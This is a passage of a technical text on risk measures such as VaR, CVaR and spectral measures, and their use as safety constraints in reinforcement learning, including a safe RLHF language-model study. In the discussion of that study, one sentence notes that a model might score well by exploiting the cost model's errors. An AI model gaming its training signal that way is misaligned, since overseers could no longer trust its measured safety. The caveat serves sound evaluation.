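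A designer can also keep CVaR and forecast it together with VaR. Ziegel left open whether a scoring function exists for the pair. Fissler and Ziegel later proved that one does, and Brehmer (2017) reviews the proof in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*.

He and his colleagues are not satisfied with this. They compare a model that reports the correct VaR but understates CVaR with a model that reports the correct CVaR but understates VaR by the same percentage. In their example, the model with the wrong CVaR gets the better joint score for any understatement below 45%. They are right that a joint score should not be read as a measure of CVaR accuracy alone. But each model gets one number wrong, and a model that got both right would score better than either. A designer who wants to compare CVaR forecasts can give every model the same accurate VaR.

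Elicitability matters in reinforcement learning when a neural network has to predict the risk of the remaining cost from each situation. One can train a network to predict VaR by minimising the average penalty. A network for CVaR has to predict VaR as well, which is a small extra burden. (VaR also has some advantages in dynamic programming and with randomised policies, which depend on how risk changes over an episode.)

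### The change in bank regulation

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has already weighed many of these considerations. Under its earlier rules, banks set capital for their trading books from the VaR of a ten-day loss at the 0.99 level. A 2009 revision added a second VaR, calculated for stressed conditions such as a financial crisis. The 2019 rules replaced VaR with CVaR (called expected shortfall in the rules) at the 0.975 level, also calculated for stressed conditions. He and colleagues report that the main argument for the change was tail risk, because VaR does not measure how far a loss exceeds it.

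For normally distributed losses, replacing VaR at 0.99 with CVaR at 0.975 raises the measured risk only from 2.33 to 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The two measures differ more when the tail is fatter than normal, and CVaR is then usually the larger.

The committee kept VaR for backtesting, which compares a bank's forecasts with the losses that followed. If the forecasts of VaR at 0.99 are right, losses should exceed them on about 2.5 days in a 250-day trading year, so a supervisor can test the forecasts by counting those days. He et al. found no equally direct test for CVaR in the literature, which is one of their reasons for preferring the median shortfall.

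The difficulty is greater for banks than for designers. A bank's portfolio and market conditions change every day, so it sees only one loss from each day's distribution. A designer with a simulator can run the same policy thousands of times and estimate its CVaR directly. After deployment, conditions change and severe accidents are too rare to average, but counting the episodes whose losses exceed a forecast VaR is still a useful check on the simulator.

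## Coherent measures as worst-case expectations

Each coherent risk measure is the largest expected cost over some set of alternative probability distributions, so a limit on the measure is a limit on expected cost that must hold under every distribution in the set. This allows for error when a designer estimates a policy's CVaR in a simulator, whose probabilities are never exactly right.

### The representation theorem

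Suppose an episode has finitely many possible outcomes. A *probability law* Q gives each outcome a probability, and E_Q[C] is the expected cost under Q. A risk measure ρ is coherent exactly when there is a nonempty, closed and convex set 𝒬 of laws such that, for every cost C,

ρ(C) = max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[C].

The set 𝒬 is the *risk envelope* of ρ. If 𝒬 contains only the model's law P, ρ is the expected cost under P. If 𝒬 contains every law, ρ is the worst-case cost, because one of those laws puts all its probability on the outcome with the highest cost.

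Artzner and colleagues described their result as the universality of scenario-based methods. Suppose a designer has one simulator for dry roads, one for wet roads and one for ice, and takes the largest of the three expected costs. This is a coherent measure whose envelope consists of the simulators' three probability laws and all their mixtures. By the theorem, every coherent measure is a worst-case expected cost over some set of laws, though it may need infinitely many. The axioms don't involve probabilities, so the designer need not decide which simulator is right.

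It is easy to check that a worst-case expectation satisfies the axioms:

- Monotonicity: if C ≤ C′ in every outcome, then E_Q[C] ≤ E_Q[C′] under every law, so the largest value for C cannot exceed the largest value for C′.
- Translation invariance: adding k to the cost adds k to its expectation under every law, and therefore to the largest one.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying the cost by λ ≥ 0 multiplies every expectation by λ.
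- Subadditivity: let Q be the worst law for C + C′. Then ρ(C + C′) = E_Q[C] + E_Q[C′], and neither term can exceed that cost's own maximum.

Subadditivity holds because the risk of a sum is evaluated under one law for both terms, while the separate risks can each use a different one. For example, if a car has most of its near misses with cyclists on dry roads and most of its skids on ice, no single simulator is the worst for both.

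The converse starts from a coherent ρ and builds the envelope out of its acceptance set, the costs X with ρ(X) ≤ 0.

1. Let 𝒬 contain every law under which all acceptable costs have an expectation of at most 0. By translation invariance, C − ρ(C) is acceptable, so E_Q[C] ≤ ρ(C) for every Q in 𝒬.
2. Take any number m below ρ(C), so that C − m is not acceptable. The acceptance set is a closed convex cone, and a plane through the origin separates any point outside such a cone from the cone. There are therefore weights, one for each outcome, that give every acceptable cost a weighted sum of at most 0 and give C − m a positive one.
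3. By monotonicity, a cost of −1 in one outcome and 0 in the others is acceptable, so no weight is negative. The weights are not all zero, so dividing them by their total turns them into a probability law. This law belongs to 𝒬, and the expected cost under it is greater than m.
4. Since m can be as close to ρ(C) as one likes, the largest expected cost over 𝒬 is ρ(C).

With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem also needs a continuity condition on ρ.

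### Penalties for distant laws

Föllmer and Schied found that convex risk measures have a more general form, the largest value of E_Q[C] − penalty(Q) over probability distributions Q. Föllmer and Weber give a formula for the penalty, which in cost terms is the largest expected value of any acceptable cost under Q.

This formula shows why the penalties of a coherent measure are all either zero or infinite. A cost of 0 is acceptable, so the penalty is at least 0. If some acceptable cost X has a positive expectation under Q, positive homogeneity makes every positive multiple of X acceptable too, so the penalty is infinite. Otherwise it is 0. The laws with a penalty of zero form the envelope. Without positive homogeneity, large multiples of X may be unacceptable, so the penalty can be positive and finite.

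For a safety constraint, ρ(C) ≤ d holds exactly when

E_Q[C] ≤ d + penalty(Q) for every law Q.

A coherent limit caps expected cost at the same d under every law in the envelope and doesn't constrain it under any other law. A convex limit can loosen gradually as the laws become less plausible. With the entropic measure at β = 0.1, for example, a law whose relative entropy from the model is 1 may have an expected cost of up to d + 10. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that some researchers call such problems "soft-robust". The convex limit seems closer to how people trust a model, but the designer has to express distrust in units of cost.

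### The CVaR envelope

The envelope of CVaR contains every law Q that satisfies

Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/(1−α) for every outcome ω.

At α = 0.95, no outcome can become more than 20 times as likely as it is in the model.

The worst law in this set multiplies the model probabilities of the highest-cost outcomes by 20, working down from the highest, until the new probabilities add up to 1. This happens once those outcomes have a total model probability of 0.05, though the last one may get a smaller multiple to keep the sum at exactly 1. The expected cost under this law is the average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes, which is CVaR.

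Under the worst-case distribution, the probability of the accident for policy B rises from 0.04 to 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so the risk is 0.8 × 100 = 80, as before. For policy A, 20 × 0.10 is more than 1, so the accident becomes certain and the risk is 10.

The envelope also fits together with the minimisation formula. For any law Q in the envelope and any reserve t,

E_Q[C] ≤ t + E_Q[(C − t)⁺] ≤ t + E[(C − t)⁺]/(1−α).

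The first inequality holds because C is never more than t + (C − t)⁺, and the second follows from the cap on Q. Every law in the envelope therefore gives a lower bound on CVaR, and every reserve gives an upper bound. For policy B, a law with an accident probability of 0.5 gives 50 and a reserve of 10 gives 82, so the CVaR is between 50 and 82. The highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound are both 80, so the CVaR is 80.

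### Protection against a wrong model

CVaR(C) ≤ d holds exactly when the expected cumulative cost is at most d under every probability distribution in the envelope. So if this constraint holds and the simulator understates no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 20, the true expected cost is at most d.

Suppose an accident costs 100 and the CVaR limit is 20. A policy passes if its accident probability in the simulator is at most 0.01. If the probability on the road were as high as 0.2, the expected cost would still be 20. A limit of 20 on the expected cost would have allowed an accident probability of 0.2 in the simulator, and if the probability on the road were twice that, the expected cost would be 40.

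Majumdar and Pavone call this property distributional robustness. They connect it with experiments in which people avoid bets whose probabilities they don't know. Some theories of choice explain this behaviour by assuming that people judge a bet by its worst case over a set of probability distributions.

A designer who knows the size of the possible error can choose α to match. If the simulator may understate probabilities by a factor of up to k, the matching level is α = 1 − 1/k. For policy B this gives:

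| Largest error factor k | Level α | Highest accident probability | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 1 | 100 |

The guarantee covers only the expected cost. In the example with a limit of 20, if the true accident probability is 0.2, the true CVaR is 100, five times the limit. A CVaR limit at 0.95 therefore protects against bad luck under a correct model or limits the average cost under a wrong one, but it does not fully do both. The designer has to raise the level to get both. If the true probabilities are at most 5 times the model's, then the distributions in the true CVaR envelope at 0.95 assign probabilities at most 5 × 20 = 100 times the model's. A CVaR limit at 0.99 in the simulator allows for exactly that factor, so it guarantees the same limit on the true CVaR at 0.95.

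The amount of simulator error that a factor of 20 covers depends on the kind of error. CVaR depends only on the distribution of C, so it is enough that each value of the cost is at most 20 times as likely in reality as in the model. Errors that don't affect the cost don't count toward this limit. But an outcome is a whole episode, and Grand-Clément shows that the limit applies to the product of the errors at all its steps, so an error of 10% per step in the same direction can exceed it within 32 steps.

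The CVaR envelope also probably does not describe the errors simulators actually make. When the cost varies continuously, the worst law in the envelope gives no probability to the best 95% of episodes, and few simulators are wrong in that way. If the main doubt is about the car's braking distance, the designer can run several simulators with different braking distances and limit the largest of the expected costs. This measure is coherent, and its envelope reflects the designer's actual doubt. It is not law-invariant with respect to any one simulator, because two policies with the same cost distribution in that simulator may differ in the others. That seems a good reason to drop Majumdar and Pavone's requirement that costs with the same distribution need the same deposit. The CVaR envelope is more useful to a designer who has some idea how large the errors are but not where they lie.

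### Outcomes the model leaves out

The laws in the CVaR envelope can raise an outcome's probability to at most 1/(1 − α) times its probability under the model, or 20 times at α = 0.95. An outcome with zero probability under the model therefore has zero probability under all of them. If no child ever runs into the road in the simulator, a CVaR limit doesn't account for that risk, and raising α to 0.9999 doesn't help. Entropic value-at-risk has the same restriction, although its envelope limits each law's relative entropy with respect to the model instead of the ratio of probabilities.

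Sampling creates the same problem even when the simulator is right. An accident with probability 0.001 is absent from about 37% of samples of 1,000 episodes, and a CVaR estimate from such a sample gives it no weight. An envelope can also fail to cover the true probability of an accident when the model's estimate is above zero but far too small. If the model assigns the accident a probability of one in a million and the true probability is one in a thousand, the error is a factor of 1,000, which an envelope covers only if α is at least 0.999.

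A designer can account for an outcome missing from the model in two ways, but both require someone to think of the outcome first. One is to add the outcome to the model. Suppose one training episode in 100 comes from a hand-written scenario in which a child runs out, and the rest come from the simulator. The scenario then has probability 0.01, which the CVaR envelope at 0.95 can raise to 0.2. The other is to compute the expected cost in the scenario separately and limit the larger of that number and the CVaR. The larger of two coherent measures is also coherent, and its envelope consists of all mixtures of laws from the two measures' envelopes.

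### Why value-at-risk has no envelope

VaR cannot be a worst-case expectation, because every worst-case expectation is subadditive and VaR is not. To see this directly, take again 25 equally likely outcomes, with a cost of 100 in outcome 1 and 0 in the others. The VaR of this cost is 0. If VaR had an envelope, this cost would have an expectation of at most 0 under every probability law in it, so every law would have to assign outcome 1 probability zero. The same argument applies to the other 24 outcomes. But no law can assign probability zero to all 25 outcomes, so the envelope would be empty.

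VaR does have a formula of a different shape. With finitely many outcomes,

VaR(C) = min over S of { max over ω in S of C(ω) },

where S ranges over all sets of outcomes with probability at least α. For a fixed S, the expression in braces is a coherent measure, the worst case among the outcomes in S. Taking the minimum then selects the set that makes the policy look best. For policy B, that is the set of accident-free outcomes.

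A coherent measure takes the expectation of each cost under the least favourable probability law in a fixed set. VaR instead disregards a set S of outcomes with total probability at most 5%, chosen to make the reported risk as low as possible. Subadditivity fails because S is chosen separately for each cost. If a regulator fixed S in advance for all policies, the resulting measure would be coherent. In the ten-step example, VaR can disregard the incident for any single step, but for the total it would have to disregard all ten incidents, and their combined probability exceeds 5%.

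VaR limits can still tolerate errors in the model. If the true probabilities are at most 5 times the model's, a VaR limit at 0.99 in the simulator implies the same limit at 0.95 on the road, because 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Robustness to model error alone is therefore not an argument for coherence. However, the VaR limit bounds only the probability of exceeding d, so the expected cost can keep growing as accidents become more severe, whereas the CVaR limit keeps the expected cost on the road within d.

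Artzner and colleagues had already suggested a way to fix the lack of subadditivity in quantile-based methods. Föllmer and Weber note that CVaR is the smallest law-invariant convex risk measure that is never below VaR at the same level, on a probability space rich enough for continuous distributions. So a designer who wants a convex measure that depends only on the cost distribution and keeps VaR's bound on the probability of exceeding d cannot use anything less strict than CVaR.

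## Building coherent measures from CVaR: the Kusuoka and spectral representations

A risk envelope can be any closed, convex set of probability laws, so the four axioms give a designer a very wide choice of measures. Requiring the risk to depend only on the probability distribution of C narrows that choice a great deal. Every coherent measure is then a combination of CVaRs at different levels, and the designer only has to choose the weight on each level.

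### What law invariance assumes

A law-invariant measure depends only on the distribution of C, so a designer can estimate the risk from episode totals alone.

For cumulative cost, the assumption is that only the total matters, and not when or why the harm occurs. Suppose two policies each cost 100 in 4% of episodes and nothing otherwise. One has its accidents in the first minute and the other in the last. If costs are undiscounted, a law-invariant measure gives both the same risk. Discounting makes the late accident cheaper, but it does so by changing C, before ρ comes into play. (Nested measures, which measure risk one step at a time, generally depend on when the uncertainty resolves, so they lose law invariance.)

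These measures also don't depend on what caused the harm. A car that skids on ice no driver could have seen can get the same risk value as one that runs red lights. Anyone who thinks recklessness is worse than bad luck has to assign it a larger loss or limit it separately.

Law invariance can mislead a designer who measures several systems one at a time. Suppose two fleets each have 25 cars, and every car has policy B's cost distribution and therefore a CVaR of 80. In the first fleet, exactly one car has an accident each day, so the fleet's total cost is 100 every day. In the second, all 25 cars have their accidents on the same 4% of days, so the total is 2,500 on those days and its CVaR is 2,000. The designer has to apply the measure to each fleet's total to find the difference.

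### Kusuoka's theorem

Write CVaRₐ for CVaR at level a. CVaR₀ is the expected cost and CVaR₁ is the worst case. Kusuoka proved in 2001 that every law-invariant coherent measure has the form

ρ(C) = sup over μ in M of ∫ CVaRₐ(C) μ(da).

Each μ spreads a total weight of 1 over the levels from 0 to 1, so the integral is an average of CVaRs. The measure ρ is the largest in a family M of such averages. *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures* (Pichler, 2018) states the theorem for bounded costs on a probability space without *atoms*, where one can split any event of positive probability into less likely events.

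By Kusuoka's theorem, if one policy has a higher CVaR than another at every level, no law-invariant coherent measure can rank the first as safer. Policy B has a higher CVaR than policy A at every level a, since B's is 4/(1−a), up to a maximum of 100, and A's is 1/(1−a), up to a maximum of 10. VaR at 0.95 ranks B as safer, which contradicts every measure in Kusuoka's class.

The choice of measure matters when two policies' CVaR curves cross. A steady policy that costs exactly 4 in every episode has a CVaR of 4 at every level. Policy A's CVaR is below 4 for levels under 0.75 and above 4 for levels over 0.75, so A has the lower expected cost and the steady policy has the lower CVaR at 0.95.

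The proof is easiest to follow with n equally likely outcomes. Each outcome is an atom, but equal probabilities are enough for the argument.

1. Since ρ is coherent, it is the largest expected cost over its envelope. Take any law Q in the envelope.
2. Rearranging the values of C among the outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged, so by law invariance it leaves ρ(C) unchanged. The expected cost under Q is therefore at most ρ(C) for every rearrangement. The rearrangement with the largest expected cost puts the highest cost where Q has its highest probability, the second highest cost where Q has its second highest, and so on.
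3. So ρ(C) is the largest of a family of weighted averages of the ordered costs, one for each Q. In each of them the weights never fall as the costs get worse.
4. Weights that never fall are a stack of steps: some weight shared equally by all n outcomes, some more shared by all but the cheapest, and so on up to the single worst outcome. An equal share for the worst k outcomes gives CVaR at level 1−k/n, so each weighted average is an average of CVaRs.

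Step 2 fails when the probabilities are unequal. Suppose the model has only two outcomes, an accident with probability 0.04 and no accident with probability 0.96. Two different costs on this space never have the same distribution, so every risk measure on it is trivially law-invariant. One coherent example is the expected cost computed as if the accident had probability 0.01, which gives policy B a risk of 1. But an average of CVaRs is never below the expected cost under the model's own probabilities, which is 4 for policy B, so this measure has no Kusuoka representation.

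The condition is harmless in practice because a designer can add to the model a continuous random number that doesn't affect the cost, and require law invariance on the larger space. Pichler and Shapiro (2018), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, similarly consider risk measures on spaces with atoms that are obtained by restricting risk measures on an atomless space.

The family M is not unique, because adding an average that never gives the largest value doesn't change the maximum. For example, CVaR at 0.95 needs only one member, with all its weight on the level 0.95, but adding the expected cost, CVaR at 0.5, or any mixture of the two would give the same measure. Pichler and Shapiro prove that the closed families for a given measure always include a smallest one, contained in all the others.

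### Spectral measures

A *spectral risk measure*, which Acerbi introduced in 2002, is a weighted average of quantiles. Write q(u) for the VaR of C at level u. Then

ρ(C) = ∫ φ(u) q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight function φ, also called the *risk spectrum*, must be non-negative, never decrease, and integrate to 1. A constant φ of 1 gives the expected cost. For CVaR at level 0.95, φ is 0 below that level and 20 above it.

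A single average of CVaRs leads to a weight of this kind. CVaRₐ is the integral of q(u) from a to 1, divided by 1−a. It therefore gives the quantile at u a weight of 1/(1−a) if a is at most u, and none otherwise. Averaging over levels with the weights μ gives that quantile a total weight of

φ(u) = ∫ μ(da)/(1−a), taken over the levels a from 0 to u.

As u rises the integral takes in more levels, so φ never falls. It integrates to 1 because the weight for each CVaR does. One can also go back from φ to μ, since the total weight that μ puts on levels up to v is

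(1−v)φ(v) + ∫ φ(u) du, with u running from 0 to v.

A jump of size J in φ at level a therefore corresponds to a weight of (1−a)J on CVaRₐ. The only exception is the worst case, because no ordinary function φ can put all its weight on level 1. Pichler notes that taking the largest value over a family of continuous spectra still gives the worst case.

For example, one spectral risk measure is half the expected cost plus half of CVaR at level 0.95. Its mixing measure puts 0.5 on level 0 and 0.5 on level 0.95. Below 0.95, only the expected cost contributes, so φ = 0.5. Above 0.95, both terms contribute, so φ = 0.5 + 0.5/0.05 = 10.5. These weights integrate to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 1.

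Policy B costs 100 in its worst 4% of episodes, which all lie above the level, so its risk is 100 × 0.04 × 10.5 = 42. Policy A costs 10 in its worst 10% of episodes, half of which lie above the level and half below, so its risk is 10 × (0.05 × 10.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 5.5. Averaging the expected cost and the CVaR gives the same results, (4 + 80)/2 = 42 for B and (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 for A.

This mixture corrects a weakness of CVaR, which is 20 both for a policy that costs 20 in every episode and for one that costs 20 in only 5% of them, although the first does twenty times as much harm on average. The mixture gives them 20 and 10.5. Its envelope is also more plausible. Every law in it gives each outcome between 0.5 and 10.5 times its probability in the model, so the worst law no longer assigns zero probability to the best 95% of episodes.

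### Comonotone costs

Two costs are *comonotone* if they rise and fall together in every outcome, as a car's near misses and hard braking might if both depended only on traffic. Neither can offset the other, so arguably their risks should add: ρ(C + C′) = ρ(C) + ρ(C′). This property is called *comonotone additivity*.

Every weighted average of quantiles has the property. A single ordering of the outcomes ranks both costs from lowest to highest, so it also ranks their sum. Each quantile of the sum is therefore the sum of the corresponding quantiles of the two costs.

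A measure that takes the largest of several averages may not have this property. Suppose a designer uses the larger of CVaR at 0.8 and the half-and-half mixture. Let C be 10 with probability 0.20, and let C′ be the cost of policy B, whose accidents occur only in episodes where C is 10.

| | CVaR at 0.8 | Half-and-half mixture | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| C′ | 20 | 42 | 42 |
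| C + C′ | 30 | 48 | 48 |

The separate risks of C and C′ add up to 52, but their total has a risk of 48. The columns for single averages add exactly, but the last column doesn't, because the average that is largest for C is not the one that is largest for C′.

Comonotone additivity reduces Kusuoka's family to one member. Suppose C and C′ are comonotone and the average with weights μ gives the largest value for C + C′. This average is additive for comonotone costs, so its values for C and C′ sum to ρ(C + C′), which equals ρ(C) + ρ(C′) by comonotone additivity. Neither value can exceed the corresponding risk, so both must equal it, and the same μ gives the largest value for C and for C′. By law invariance, we can replace any two costs with comonotone copies, and the argument works for any finite list of costs. A limiting step extends it to all costs. The spectral measures are therefore exactly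 the law-invariant coherent measures that are comonotone additive, which is how van Beesten (2024) defines them in *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures*. Mean-semideviation is coherent and law-invariant but not spectral.

VaR is law-invariant and comonotone additive, and it is also a weighted average of quantiles. But it puts all its weight on the quantile at α and none on the worse quantiles, so the weights drop where the costs are highest.

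To see that a drop in the weights is what breaks subadditivity, let W(p) be the total weight on the worst p share of quantiles. This is the risk of an accident that costs 1 with probability p. Take two such accidents that coincide with probability s. At least one happens with probability 2p − s, so the total cost has a risk of W(2p − s) + W(s). Subadditivity requires this to be at most 2W(p), or

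W(2p − s) − W(p) ≤ W(p) − W(s).

The left side is the weight on a band of quantiles just outside the worst p share, and the right side is the weight on an equally wide band just inside it, so the condition means that worse quantiles never get less weight. For VaR at 0.95, W is 0 up to p = 0.05 and 1 beyond it. Two accidents that never coincide, each with probability 0.04, then have a risk of 0 each but a combined risk of 1.

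### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to choose φ is to pick a few levels that the people involved find meaningful and divide the weight among them. With the half-and-half mixture, a unit of harm in the worst 5% of episodes counts 21 times as much as a unit in the other 95%. A designer can judge whether that ratio seems right more easily than they can judge a curve.

Researchers have also proposed smooth families with one parameter. Some of them give the following risks for the running example:

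| Spectrum | Highest weight | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, φ(u) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Linear, φ(u) = 2u | 2 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| Power, φ(u) = 3u² | 3 | 2.7 | 11.5 |
| Exponential, φ(u) = 3e³ᵘ/(e³ − 1) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 11.9 |
| Wang, φ(u) = exp(0.7z − 0.245), where z is the standard normal quantile at u | no limit | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Half expectation, half CVaR at 0.95 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 42 |
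| CVaR at 0.95 | 20 | 10 | 80 |

The smooth spectra penalize rare accidents much less than they appear to. An accident with probability p and cost K has a risk of at most pK times the spectrum's highest weight, so the exponential spectrum counts rare accidents at most about 3.2 times as heavily as the expected cost does. With a risk limit of 20, it allows an accident costing 100 in up to 7% of episodes, compared with 1% for CVaR at 0.95. A designer who worries about rare accidents should therefore check the highest weight first. This weight is also the largest factor by which the worst distribution in the envelope can raise an outcome's probability.

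Van Beesten offers a way to compare spectra on one scale by translating each into the level of an equivalent CVaR. The translation depends on the tail of the cost, and for a parameter r other than 0 it is

1 − (∫ (1−a)ʳ μ(da))^(1/r).

With r = 1, the formula gives the plain average of the levels in the mixture, which is the equivalent level for a uniformly distributed cost. Lower values of r correspond to heavier tails, and r = 0, taken as a limit, corresponds to an exponential tail. The half-and-half mixture is equivalent to CVaR at 0.475 for a uniform cost, at about 0.78 for an exponential one, and at about 0.87 for a power-law tail with an index of 2. For an accident with probability below 0.05, such as policy B's, direct calculation gives an equivalent level of about 0.905, which is also the formula's value at r = −1. The same spectrum can therefore produce a cautious measure for one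 kind of cost and a nearly risk-neutral one for another.

A designer can reverse the calculation by choosing the equivalent level for two or three kinds of tail and solving for the parameters of φ. The equivalent level is never lower for a heavier tail, so the chosen levels must follow that order. This seems more useful for comparing spectra than for choosing one from scratch, because the tail of a policy's cost changes as the policy learns.

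A constraint could instead limit the expected cost and the CVaR separately. A limit of 20 on the mixture admits a policy with an expected cost of 2 and a CVaR of 38, and also one that costs 20 every time. Two limits would stop the designer from accidentally letting a decrease in one measure offset an increase in the other, and each is easier to explain than the mixture. The mixture is better if the designer is willing to trade one for the other at a fixed rate.

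### Quantile weights in fine-tuning a language model

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested several of these weightings on a language model. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions. A reward model then scored how helpful each response was, and a cost model scored how harmful it was. Both were trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses. The baseline was Safe RLHF, an earlier method that maximises the reward under a limit on expected cost.

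Chittepu and colleagues replaced that limit with a comparison of cost distributions. Let q(u) be the quantiles of cost for the model in training and q₀(u) those for the model it started from. Their constraint is

∫ φ(u) (q₀(u) − q(u))⁺ du ≥ 10,

which requires a weighted improvement of at least 10 over the starting model. The constraint counts the quantiles that improve and leaves out those that get worse. Its guarantee, that the spectral risk falls by at least 10, therefore requires that no quantile worsen. With equal weights, a model could lower the cost of its better half of responses by 20, raise the cost of its worse half by 100, and meet the constraint while its average cost rose by 40. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the condition and report that such reversals typically shrink towards zero as training proceeds.

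They judged the results in two ways. The cost model from training classified responses to held-out prompts as safe or unsafe. Separately, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training. The figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations where they are at least 0.01:

| Constraint in training | Share of safe responses | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss (%) |
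|---|---|---|
| CVaR weights | 0.97 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| Exponential weights | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |
| Power weights | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |
| Wang weights | 0.96 | 24.7 / 49.7 / 25.5 |
| Linear weights | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| Equal weights | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| VaR weights | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| Expected-cost limit (Safe RLHF) | 0.93 | |

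The starting model gave safe responses 55% of the time. On the first test, CVaR weights ranked highest and VaR weights lowest, roughly as the theory would suggest. Equal weights did about as well as the ordinary expected-cost limit, so the gain seems to come from weighting the tail rather than from the new form of constraint.

The model trained with CVaR weights had a lower CVaR than the Safe RLHF model, but its average cost was higher and it scored lower for helpfulness under the reward model. The models trained with exponential, power and Wang weights were about as helpful as the Safe RLHF model.

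The evidence against VaR is weaker than it looks in the first column. The result for VaR weights varied a lot between runs. On HarmBench, their win rate exceeded their loss rate by 7.8 points, compared with 3.7 points for CVaR weights, but the VaR figures had standard deviations of about 10 points, so this is not evidence that VaR weights are better. The first test was also judged by the same cost model used in training, so a model that had learned to exploit the cost model's errors would score well.

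It was also not a clean test of VaR. Chittepu and colleagues used a level of 0.9 and spread the VaR weight over the neighbouring quantiles with a bell curve of width 0.1. The worst quantile therefore kept about 60% of the peak weight, whereas true VaR would give it none. They state in the caption that VaR weights improved on Safe RLHF when measured by those same weights, but the table lists −2.95 ± 10.93, which is no improvement.

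Two features of the set-up limit how far the results apply to cumulative cost. First, the cost is that of one response, so each episode has a single step and harm cannot build up. Second, the cost model was trained on comparisons, which fix differences between scores on a log-odds scale but do not make a cost of 100 ten times as bad as a cost of 10. A spectral risk on that scale has no natural interpretation as an amount of harm. An advantage of comparing whole distributions is that an improvement at every quantile remains an improvement on any other scale that puts the responses in the same order.

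### Spectral measures in reinforcement learning

Other work trains policies on a spectral measure over whole episodes. The minimisation formula for CVaR makes this possible, because one can apply it at every level in the mixture. With weights w₁, …, wₙ on levels a₁, …, aₙ below 1,

ρ(C) = min over t₁, …, tₙ of Σ wᵢ { tᵢ + E[(C − tᵢ)⁺]/(1−aᵢ) }.

Once the reserves tᵢ are fixed, the right-hand side is the expected value of a piecewise linear function of C. For the half-and-half mixture, an extra unit of cost adds 0.5 below the reserve and 10.5 above it, and these slopes are the values of φ. A spectral measure thus amounts to a severity scale that gets steeper at quantiles of the policy's own cost, so the scale shifts as the policy improves.

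In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) alternate between training a policy on the severity scale given by fixed reserves and resetting the reserves to the quantiles of the new policy. The policy has to observe the total so far and the current discount factor. They show that each round of the idealised algorithm leaves the objective no worse, so its values converge, but they don't show that the limit is the best possible value. A search over every reserve could find the best policy, but they think it would take too much computation.

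They maximise returns instead of limiting costs, so higher numbers are better, and the "worst 20%" column is the counterpart of CVaR at 0.8. The two tasks are trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average, and landing a simulated spacecraft in wind:

| Training objective | Trading: average | Trading: worst 20% | Landing: average | Landing: worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
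| Half average, half worst 20% | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |
| Worst 20% only | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |

In trading, the mixture gave an intermediate result, as expected. In landing, the policy trained on the mixture did better in its worst 20% of episodes than the policy trained on those episodes alone. The standard deviations between runs were 11 to 21 points, so this difference may be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that an algorithm that trains only on the worst 20% learns nothing from the other 80%, a problem known as "blindness to success".

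The mixture helps a safety constraint in the same way. For an accident that costs 100 with probability p, CVaR at 0.95 is 100 whenever p is above 0.05. The half-and-half mixture is 50 + 50p over that range, so it falls when p falls.

In a second paper, Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, extend the method to learning from a fixed set of recorded data. One test divided money between US shares, gold and cash, with training on the first 80% of twenty years of prices and testing on the rest. A score of 100 is the average return of an expert policy:

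| Objective (weight on average / weight on worst 20%) | Average in the test period | Worst 20% in the test period |
|---|---|---|
| Method with no risk measure | 100.0 ± 1.9 | 0.8 ± 2.2 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 94.3 ± 5.7 | 11.7 ± 15.5 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 84.5 ± 8.8 | 30.7 ± 15.9 |
| 0 / 1 | 87.4 ± 16.5 | 33.2 ± 40.6 |

Putting all the weight on the tail gave almost the same result in the worst 20% as putting a weight of 0.8 there, but with more than twice the variation between runs. A designer who trains only one policy therefore has good reason to keep some weight on the average.

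The gains did not hold in every task. When the objective put a weight of 0.2 on the average and 0.8 on the worst 20%, a simulated two-legged walker trained on recorded data scored 81.9 in its worst 20% of episodes, against 69.8 for the same algorithm without a risk measure. A simulated one-legged hopper scored 43.4 with the risk measure and 56.6 without it, and its average fell as well. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates of the tail quantiles caused the drop, since few recorded episodes fall in the tail.

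Both papers use the spectral measure as the objective. They cite work by Kim and colleagues (2024) that uses it as a constraint, but criticise that method's gradient search over the severity scale as computationally demanding. The formula with several reserves applies directly to a constraint, as the formula with one reserve does for CVaR. Noise in the tail estimate matters more in a constraint, because it can admit a policy that is over the limit rather than just reduce performance somewhat.

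## Entropic value-at-risk and mean-semideviation

Kusuoka's theorem also covers law-invariant coherent measures that are not spectral. These take the largest of several averages of CVaRs, and two are in common use. *Entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR) is never below CVaR at the same level and is often close to the worst case. *Mean-semideviation* is the expected cost plus a multiple of the typical excess above it. When costs are never negative, its simplest form is at most twice the expected cost.

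### Deriving EVaR from Chernoff's inequality

Ahmadi-Javid introduced EVaR in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012). It starts from Chernoff's inequality, a standard way to bound the probability of a large value:

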